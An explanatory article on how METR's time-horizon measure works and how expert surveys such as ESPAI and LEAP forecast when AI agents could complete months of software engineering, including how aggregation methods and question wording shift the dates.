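# Expert forecasts of when AI agents can do months of software engineering, and how question wording changes them

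## What does it mean for an AI agent to do months of software engineering?

Researchers who track artificial intelligence (AI) ask experts, and forecasters with good track records, when AI agents will be able to complete software projects that take a skilled person months. The answers vary widely, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because the questions differ in what they count as months of work, how often an agent has to succeed, and what form the answer must take. Much of this forecasting relies on the time horizon, a measure that the nonprofit METR introduced in 2025, and the milestone is hard to state precisely without it.

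An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that works on a task through many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. The model only produces text, so a second program, the scaffold, connects it to a computer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used a simple scaffold for most of the models it tested. The model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command, until it submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. Test results therefore depend on both the model and the scaffold. When METR changed its testing software for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it ran five models on both versions, and two of them did significantly better on the old one.

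Task difficulty is hard to define for AI agents because people and AI find different things hard. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, David Rein, one of the researchers behind METR's measure, gave this as a reason for using human working time. Models could by then solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can do, but they still failed at errands not much harder than booking a flight. A scale based on how few people can do a task would not capture that weakness. METR instead asks how long a task takes someone who already has the right expertise. Rein hoped this would better reflect the number of actions a person has to string together, though he conceded that "number of actions" is a vague idea. The interviewer objected that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation take about the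 same time for people who can do them, though the equation seems harder. Rein accepted this because the measure is meant to leave expertise out.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The first step is to measure how long tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, in more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers estimated the time themselves for 21 tasks.

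A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which keeps one slow worker from dominating the figure. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half.

Next the agent attempts the same tasks, typically eight times each, and each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail. By the time of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the suite had grown to about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR gives each task in a large family less weight, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

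The third step is to fit a curve to the passes and fails. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from nearly 100% down to nearly 0%:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds, *t* is the task's length in human time, and *h* and *β* are numbers fitted for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. *β* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 80%, which is *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/*β*.

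Suppose an agent makes 80 attempts at each of five task lengths, with these invented results:

| Human time per task | Successes in 80 attempts | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 75 | 94% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 64 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 40 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 16 | 20% | 20% |
| 64 hours | 5 | 6% | 6% |

The best fit has *h* at 4 hours and *β* very close to 1, so the formula simplifies to *h*/(*h* + *t*). For a one-hour task, that gives 4/5, or 80%. This agent therefore has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The formula also gives about 2% (4/171) for a 167-hour task, but the table has no tasks near that length, and METR's own measurements have the same problem once horizons pass about 16 hours.

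The use of logarithms assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for the agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that it fails between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28–47%. The growth rate of horizons changed by less than 10% under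 every variation.

METR reports a 95% confidence interval for each horizon, which it calculates by randomly resampling tasks and attempts thousands of times and recomputing the horizon each time. In the January 2026 revision, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. With intervals this wide, small differences between models' estimated horizons mean very little.

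### Two common misreadings

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent's "time horizon" measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, not how long it can keep running, as the name might suggest. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A three-month task is therefore one that would take a person three months, however long the agent takes, and an agent that finished it overnight would still have done a three-month task.

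An agent fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% horizon, so it is also a mistake to treat that horizon as a length of work one can safely hand over. METR tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would not have helped with the tasks it always failed. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR said that some work, where errors are serious or hard to spot, needs success rates of 98% or more to be worth automating. Nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon, because that would take around 300 very different tasks at every length, nearly all of them free of faults.

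Evidence from workplaces supports this conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% success, horizons on METR's scale were 33 times those that OpenAI reported for its internal work, and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR-scale figures from an index of other benchmarks. They also compare tidy test tasks with messy office work, so the gap reflects the different kinds of task as well as a lack of reliability.

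### What two or three work-months contain

A work-month is about 167 hours of work by one skilled person, which is one-twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. Multi-month software engineering starts at two work-months, or about 333 hours, and three work-months are 500 hours.

In a hypothetical but ordinary project, one engineer has to replace a company's ten-year-old subscription billing program, which everyone is afraid to change. The engineer spends 80 hours reading the old code and finding out from the accountants why certain customers get odd discounts, then 160 hours writing the new system. Moving ten years of invoices into a new database takes 60 hours, and tracing every difference between the old and new totals, down to the cent, takes another 60. Security checks and the switch to the new system take the last 40. The total is 400 hours, or 2.4 work-months.

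The parts of this project depend on each other, so a wrong guess about rounding in the first week causes a mismatch in the eighth. METR counts work as one task only if its parts are connected in this way. By its definition, a thousand one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people (or copies of an agent) could each do one. Likewise, four hundred unrelated one-hour bug fixes would take 400 hours but would not be multi-month engineering in the sense that matters here.

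The billing project also differs from all of METR's tasks because the engineer has to talk to accountants. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. In its January note, METR acknowledges that most human work lasting months involves other people. It asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project given the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the job with no supervision. METR says there is no right answer, since none of its tasks involves back-and-forth with a person. If a question about "months of software engineering" doesn't specify how much supervision the AI gets, each forecaster has to make their own assumption.

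How many months a project takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real issues from METR's code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better, so METR advises reading its two-hour tasks as tasks that take a new hire or freelancer two hours. The gap is presumably smaller on a project of several months, because a newcomer learns the code once and then uses that knowledge for weeks, but these tests involved only short jobs.

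Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing one month as the horizon to forecast. The first is that new employees start to create value for their employer after about a month, so an agent that can handle a month-long task might be able to learn the background of a job as a person does. The second came from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2023 that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for the same task would surpass humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Ngo was considering all kinds of intellectual work, while METR's horizon covers software and related research.

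Automating software work would matter economically in itself, but many forecasters care more about its effect on AI research, which consists largely of writing code and running experiments. Agents that could carry out research projects of several months could help to build their successors. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate would then take only months. There may already be signs that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the size of this effect at that company. A news report, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), describes the finding as a possible doubling of the pace of progress there. Outsiders can check little of this, since Anthropic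 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

These stakes help explain why forecasters keep using an imperfect measure. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of advanced AI, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this description while criticising reliance on the measure.

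### The vocabulary of a probability forecast

A careful forecaster gives a range of possibilities instead of a single date or number. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) restates the forecast, which had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Cotra thought the result was equally likely to be above or below 24 hours, with a one in five chance of it being below about 15, one in five of it being above about 40, and three in five of it being in between.

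Forecasts of dates work the same way. A forecaster's median date for a milestone is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have happened. For a group, "median" instead means the middle answer. If five people give median dates of 2027, 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2060, the group's median is 2029, while the average is almost 2036 because of the one late answer.

A second source of confusion is that "50%" can refer to the forecaster's confidence or to the agent's success rate. Someone whose median date for a 50% horizon of two work-months is 2029 thinks there is an even chance that, by 2029, some agent will succeed at about half of tasks of that length. The median date for an agent that succeeds at 80% of them should normally be later.

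Finally, a forecast needs a resolution rule, a stated procedure for deciding whether the event has happened. Cotra's prediction shows why. When METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 a few weeks later, its estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval contains the whole range between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles and extends well beyond it, so the prediction can be scored only if everyone agrees beforehand to use METR's central estimate.

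## How do researchers turn experts' opinions into a forecast?

Cotra's forecast was one person's judgment. To learn what a field expects, researchers ask many people the same questions and combine the answers. They have to decide whom to invite, how to handle contradictory answers and which kind of average to use, and some of these decisions can shift the forecast by decades.

Two projects document their methods in enough detail for readers to follow each step, from inviting experts to producing results. The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which collects quick answers from a very large number of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a smaller group whose members answer a few questions every month and explain their answers in writing.

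### ESPAI: thousands of researchers, sixteen minutes each

Katja Grace of AI Impacts led ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2023 round. The researchers collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", because a more specific description might have attracted more people with strong views on AI's dangers.

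The team tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to one group of about a thousand people and nothing to another. The group offered payment responded at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone and then sent at least four reminders. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%. The team estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes.

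Respondents didn't have time to answer every question, so the survey software assigned most questions at random. Each respondent who got the questions on specific tasks saw four out of 39, which gave each task about 250 estimates. One task was to build a website that handles payments, from a set of specifications and with no further human help. This is probably a smaller project than replacing a ten-year-old billing program. Respondents estimated when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded AI labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

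Other questions were about much broader milestones. A group of 1,714 people forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could do the same for every occupation.

Each estimate consists of three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents got fixed-probabilities questions, which ask how many years it will take until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half got fixed-years questions, which ask for the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for HLMI). The two formats give noticeably different dates. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explained that they gave the formats equal weight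 because they did not know which was more accurate.

The team had to clean the raw answers. It removed 555 answers because the probabilities fell as the years went on, which is impossible because a milestone reached within 10 years has also been reached within 20. If someone entered "2033" instead of a number of years, the team changed it to 10, and it changed "never" to 100 million years.

### LEAP: the same people every month

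Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, defined experts differently, as the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. They looked for them among computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, using citation counts, conference programs, lists of contributors to major models and think tanks' staff pages. They also let invitees recommend others, asking them to name two colleagues they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

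Of the 4,013 experts on the extended invitation lists, 280 took part, or about 7%. The full expert panel has 339 members, apparently because it also counts people who came in by other routes, such as recommendations. There are also two comparison groups. One is made up of 60 of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited, who are generalists who earned the label through high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The other is made up of 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had already worked hard on the institute's earlier studies.

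| | ESPAI 2023 | LEAP experts | LEAP superforecasters | LEAP public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,778 | 339 | 60 | 1,400 |
| Pay per survey | $50 | $167 | $83 | $8 |
| Median time per survey | 16 min | 44 min | 90 min | 29 min |

A LEAP survey has only five or six forecasting questions, so its experts spend far longer on each one than ESPAI's respondents do. They also see background information and past data, and they explain their forecasts in writing, averaging 92 words per answer. ESPAI asks only a random subset of its respondents open questions. Across LEAP's first three surveys, the three groups wrote 1.7 million words, which the institute uses to work out why people disagree. It gives prizes for the best reasoning, and it removed two experts and 35 members of the public who rushed through the surveys and wrote almost nothing.

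LEAP also pays for accuracy. Each question has a resolution rule, and the institute awards prizes using proper scoring rules, formulas under which forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. A well-known one is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they exaggerate and say 100%, they expect 0.30. ESPAI pays respondents the same $50 whether or not their answers turn out to be accurate.

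LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who is answering. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first time that panelists revisited a question from the opening survey of summer 2025. However, the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% from the first to the second, and by only 4% from the second to the third. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

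Each round of ESPAI surveys a different sample, and the pool grew from two publication venues in 2022 to six in 2023. Grace and colleagues checked whether the wider pool could explain the change in forecasts, and found that respondents from the two original venues held much the same views as the full 2023 sample.

### From separate answers to one date

An ESPAI respondent gives three points and nothing in between. Grace and colleagues fill the gaps by fitting a gamma curve, a smooth line that starts at 0% today and rises toward 100%, with a shape set by two adjustable numbers. A computer picks the two numbers that bring the curve as close as possible to the three points, by minimizing the sum of the squared differences in probability. For each future year, the team then takes the average of all the respondents' curves:

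$$F(t) = \frac{F_1(t) + F_2(t) + \dots + F_N(t)}{N}$$

Here *F*₁(*t*) is the first respondent's probability that the milestone happens within *t* years, and *N* is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

As an example, three invented experts answer a fixed-probabilities question. Ada gives the milestone a 10% chance of being reached within 9 months, 50% within 5 years and 90% within 17 years. For the same probabilities, Ben answers 3, 20 and 66 years, and Cleo answers 12, 80 and 266 years. The simplest kind of gamma curve fits each expert's answers almost exactly. On these curves, the chance that the milestone hasn't been reached halves every 5 years for Ada, every 20 for Ben and every 80 for Cleo.

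| Years from now | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 16% | 4% | 23% |
| 10 | 75% | 29% | 8% | 38% |
| 17 | 91% | 45% | 14% | 50% |
| 20 | 94% | 50% | 16% | 53% |
| 40 | over 99% | 75% | 29% | 68% |
| 80 | nearly 100% | 94% | 50% | 81% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 17 years. The three experts' own medians are 5, 20 and 80 years. The mean of those medians is 35 years, more than twice as long as 17, and the middle one is 20. The 17-, 20- and 35-year figures are all fair summaries of the same answers.

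They differ because averaging probabilities limits the influence of very late dates. Suppose Cleo changes her answer to "never". Her probability drops to zero in every year, and the averaged curve now reaches 50% after about 23 years instead of 17. If "never" counts as 100 million years, however, the average of the three medians jumps to 33 million. The real data have the same problem. Among people who answered the fixed-probabilities question on FAOL, the middle answer for the 50% point was 70 years, while the ordinary average was about 784,000 years, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

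On many questions, LEAP instead asks each person for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Its headline figure is the median of the 50th percentiles, which would be Ben's 20 years in the example. That median leaves out how unsure each person is, so Murphy and colleagues also combine everyone's full range of answers into a pooled distribution, much as ESPAI does, and calculate where its spread comes from. Across the questions that allowed such ranges, 49% of the variation came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. An averaged curve alone can't separate the two, because a hundred people who are all unsure can produce the same curve as two confident groups who disagree.

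### How much the method moves the result

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 ESPAI answers with several of these choices changed. The reanalysis used the median probability for each year instead of the mean. In the invented example, the median follows Ben's curve in every year. Adamczewski also replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass exactly through all three points. The HLMI and FAOL answers were merged with equal weight, Adamczewski reasoning that a machine able to do every task should be able to do every job.

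| Milestone and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The last row differs from the first in three ways, so the 26-year gap between 2047 and 2073 isn't due to the averaging method alone. Curve fitting contributes very little to the gap. Gamma curves fit more than 15% of individual answers very badly (for one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the curve shows 99.98%), but these errors almost disappear in the average.

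Switching from the mean to the median matters more, and it mainly makes the forecast look more confident. Ada, Ben and Cleo's averaged curve climbs from 20% to 80% between year 4 and year 75, while the median curve, Ben's, does so between year 6 and year 46. Averaging also helps to explain the strange date of 2843. Most respondents' curves have FAOL as nearly certain by 2500, but a sizeable minority's are still far lower and hold the average down. For years near the end of this century, opinion on FAOL clusters near 0% and near 100%, so the average falls in between, where few respondents are.

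Neither method is clearly right. Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement, and chose it partly because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. Some statisticians prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. This method doesn't work on ESPAI's data because many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can force the whole group's result to the same extreme.

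Merging HLMI and FAOL is also open to dispute, because respondents may have understood them as different events. Adamczewski merged them on the grounds that readers will remember one number and, if given two, will choose selectively. Among 20 papers citing the survey, seven reported either result, and six of those gave only the earlier HLMI date. Adamczewski would rather replace the single date with two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts welcomed the reanalysis as an improvement. The journal version of the survey paper, published in October 2025, nevertheless kept the gamma curves, the mean and the two separate results.

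### The people who don't answer

About 15% of the researchers ESPAI contacted replied, and critics have asked whether they are typical. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace answers that this response rate is normal. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, though about 10% is expected when more than 20,000 people are invited. A similar survey of AI researchers published in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. But a sample can still be skewed even if the response rate is normal.

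Grace and colleagues got better evidence about non-response by comparing public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as invitees in general. Most such characteristics had no detectable link with people's forecasts, but respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. People with such degrees were also somewhat less likely to respond, so a perfectly balanced sample would probably give a slightly earlier date. The shortage of industry researchers could matter more for questions about software agents, because some of these researchers work with models that outsiders haven't seen.

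Some critics suspect that people worried about AI are more likely to take part. Grace accepts that this is probably true of AI safety researchers, but thinks there are too few of them to matter, since only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. In the strongest check in the FAQ, respondents who had given little thought to the social impact of very advanced AI gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence about the survey's most quoted figure on risk, but weaker evidence about dates, which respondents could get wrong for different reasons.

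People who quit halfway are a smaller problem than people who never started. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace lists bias from people who never started as a limitation of the survey, and suggests paying some invitees far more than $50 to see whether their answers differ.

LEAP's lower response rate among experts left some groups overrepresented and others underrepresented. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a social movement closely involved in AI safety, compared with 14% of the people they had set out to represent. Employees of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the target group. The researchers corrected for this by giving less weight to answers from overrepresented groups and more to answers from underrepresented ones, which hardly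 changed the headline results.

Weighting works only if the lab employees who joined think like those who declined, and here a few dozen people represent all of them. Several panelists also skip questions on which they have inside information. This is proper, but it means some of the best-informed people may not answer the questions where their knowledge would help most.

### Are AI researchers good forecasters?

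Publishing a paper at an AI conference shows skill at research, which is different from skill at prediction. Grace and colleagues make this point and cite studies in which experts forecast poorly in their own fields. Their data also give reason to doubt the forecasts, because respondents disagree so widely that most must be far from the truth, and their answers change with details of wording that shouldn't matter.

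Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to regulate a technology or speed it up is already guessing how it will develop, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of the official who decides. Even a poor forecast can correct a false belief about what researchers think, such as that nobody in the field is worried. Grace recommends treating the results as rough estimates that need closer study, and warns against acting on the exact numbers.

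Grace and colleagues also point out that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging works when people's errors are independent, because they then tend to cancel out. But AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same products appear, so they may share a mistaken assumption about what limits progress, and surveying more of them wouldn't remove that error.

Superforecasters have a record of accuracy and no career in AI, so their forecasts are a partial check on the experts'. In LEAP's first three surveys, they mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. This makes it less likely that professional enthusiasm explains the experts' answers, though it doesn't show that either group is right. The superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, which may not have prepared them well to forecast a technology over decades. Neither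 ESPAI nor LEAP selects people for experience running long software projects, though that experience would help in judging what an agent must do to finish one.

The direct way to test forecasters is to compare their past predictions with what happened. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time, but checking this takes many questions whose answers are known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, lists the shortage of such questions among the field's main weaknesses. LEAP has included some questions that resolve as early as the end of 2025, partly to find out whether the people who do well on them make different long-run forecasts.

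ESPAI's forecasts may also be out of date. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts. Its respondents answered in October 2023, before METR introduced the time horizon.

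## What dates have surveyed experts given?

Researchers have seldom asked experts when AI will be able to do months of software engineering. Instead, they have asked about a day's work, programming jobs of unstated length, and what would follow if AI could carry out month-long research. Forecasts about a day's work are the easiest to score because researchers can check them against METR's measurements.

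### A day of software work

In LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists when some AI model would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a human expert "8 hours or more". The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

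There is a good deal of uncertainty around these medians. The institute's summary has no quartiles for the software question, but other LEAP questions suggest how wide the spread is. In the same survey, experts forecast when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. That 26-year gap, around a central date of 2050, reflects the uncertainty of individual forecasters. Forecasters also disagree with each other, even about the next few years of programming. LEAP's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, included a question about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*,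 the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The superforecasters gave an earlier date than the experts, which is odd because in LEAP's first four surveys they had tended to predict less progress where the two groups differed. The superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts. Both groups have twice rated the impact they expect AI to have by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as the credit card and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters still expect slightly less impact overall, even though they expect AI to be able to do day-long software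 tasks two years sooner. These views are consistent if one expects AI to learn to program quickly and the rest of the economy to respond slowly.

The experts' answers are harder to reconcile with each other. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is growth of about 2.3 times in eight months. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes almost the same growth, but the median expert allowed up to four years for it. The superforecasters gave nearly the same figure for 2026 but allowed at most two years to reach 8 hours.

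The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, but the questions could also have caused the mismatch. Experts had to estimate a task length for a given date in one question and a date for a given task length in the other, and people often become more cautious when they have to name a year. The phrase "8 hours or more" is also ambiguous, because it could include tasks of several weeks, which would make 80% success a much harder target than an 80% horizon of eight hours. Most panelists probably took it to mean eight-hour tasks, which is how the institute describes the forecast.

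Even on that reading, the milestone is far short of months of work. Two work-months are about 42 times eight hours, so the 80% horizon would have to double between five and six more times. The gap is smaller if a 50% chance of success is enough. Agents' 50% horizons have been four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, so an agent that met LEAP's target would probably have a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours, about three doublings short of two work-months. LEAP's panelists gave no date for either of these longer targets, so estimating one requires assuming a growth rate.

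### Programming jobs of unstated length

ESPAI's respondents were asked about specific jobs but not told how long each would take a person. Grace and colleagues combined the answers from October 2023, which gave two software milestones at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028: building a website that handles payments, and downloading a large language model and fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples).

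ESPAI's date of 2028 matches the LEAP superforecasters' date for eight-hour tasks, but the two forecasts describe different events. ESPAI respondents estimate when a leading lab could reach the milestone within a year if it tried, even if nobody has built the system. LEAP's milestone requires an actual model that succeeds four times out of five across many tasks. A task should therefore become feasible in ESPAI's sense before a model meets LEAP's standard, by a year or more if labs have no particular reason to work on it.

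It is also unclear how much work a payment site involves. A freelancer might add a checkout page to a small shop's website in a few days, but a team could spend months on a site that has to handle refunds, fraud checks, several currencies and an annual audit. The combined forecast mixes dates from respondents who imagined the first job with dates from those who imagined the second. The work involved in fine-tuning a model varies too. A first attempt may take an afternoon, while a model good enough to sell may take many rounds of data collection and testing. Neither milestone specifies the size of the job, so neither can substitute for a question about multi-month software engineering.

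The descriptions are so plain because almost all the questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) matched those of 2016 and 2022, which let the team track changes in opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. But this also means the questions date from a time when language models could not operate a computer and there was little point in asking how long a project an AI could manage by itself.

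AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the next round, held in 2024. The rest of the title sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". These respondents also answered before METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. Only much smaller studies have collected opinions informed by that measure.

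### If AI could do a month of research

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey in 2025 that did mention month-long work. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much faster AI would progress if it passed certain tests of research ability by 2027. In one hypothetical result, AI did better than human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. Participants estimated how much faster AI would then progress, but did not have to say when AI would achieve that result.

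They forecast whether a threefold acceleration would occur before 2029. METR defined this as "effective compute" growing as much in a two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and better methods would have halved the computing power needed to match the old model, effective compute has risen fourfold.

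| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats researchers at month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concluded that a result on month-long projects would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement on this question. The figures support this, but nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters, while the experts' median rose by half a percentage point. The experts may have already expected AI to manage such projects soon, or they may have thought that other things were the main obstacles to faster progress. They did respond strongly to a different hypothetical result, in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case they thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

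The superforecasters' two answers also contain a rough forecast of the milestone itself. Take one person who gives an 8% chance of acceleration overall, and 18% if AI beats researchers at month-long projects. Let *q* be that person's probability that AI will do so. The futures in which it does contribute 18% × *q* to the overall chance, and this contribution can't be larger than the whole:

$$0.18 \times q \le 0.08, \quad \text{so} \quad q \le 0.44$$

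Such a person must put the chance that AI will pass the month-long test in time below 50%. Medians from ten people may not fit this rule exactly, and the projects were in research, where ideas matter as well as code. Still, this suggests that the typical superforecaster in 2025 did not expect AI to be doing months of skilled technical work by 2027. For the experts, the same calculation allows any probability up to 98%, so it gives almost no information about their view.

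METR also asked participants about a shorter test, scoring above human level on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take a person about a day. Neither group thought such a score would be informative, partly because many expected AI to reach it by 2027 anyway. One participant thought this very likely because superhuman coding was "essentially the baseline scenario". Another warned that developers would train their models to the test without improving their broader skills. A third thought that novelty and open-ended planning mattered most for speeding up research, and that day-long tasks tested these poorly. If that is right, long projects differ from short ones in more than length, and an agent's performance on day-long tasks does not reliably predict its performance on month-long ones.

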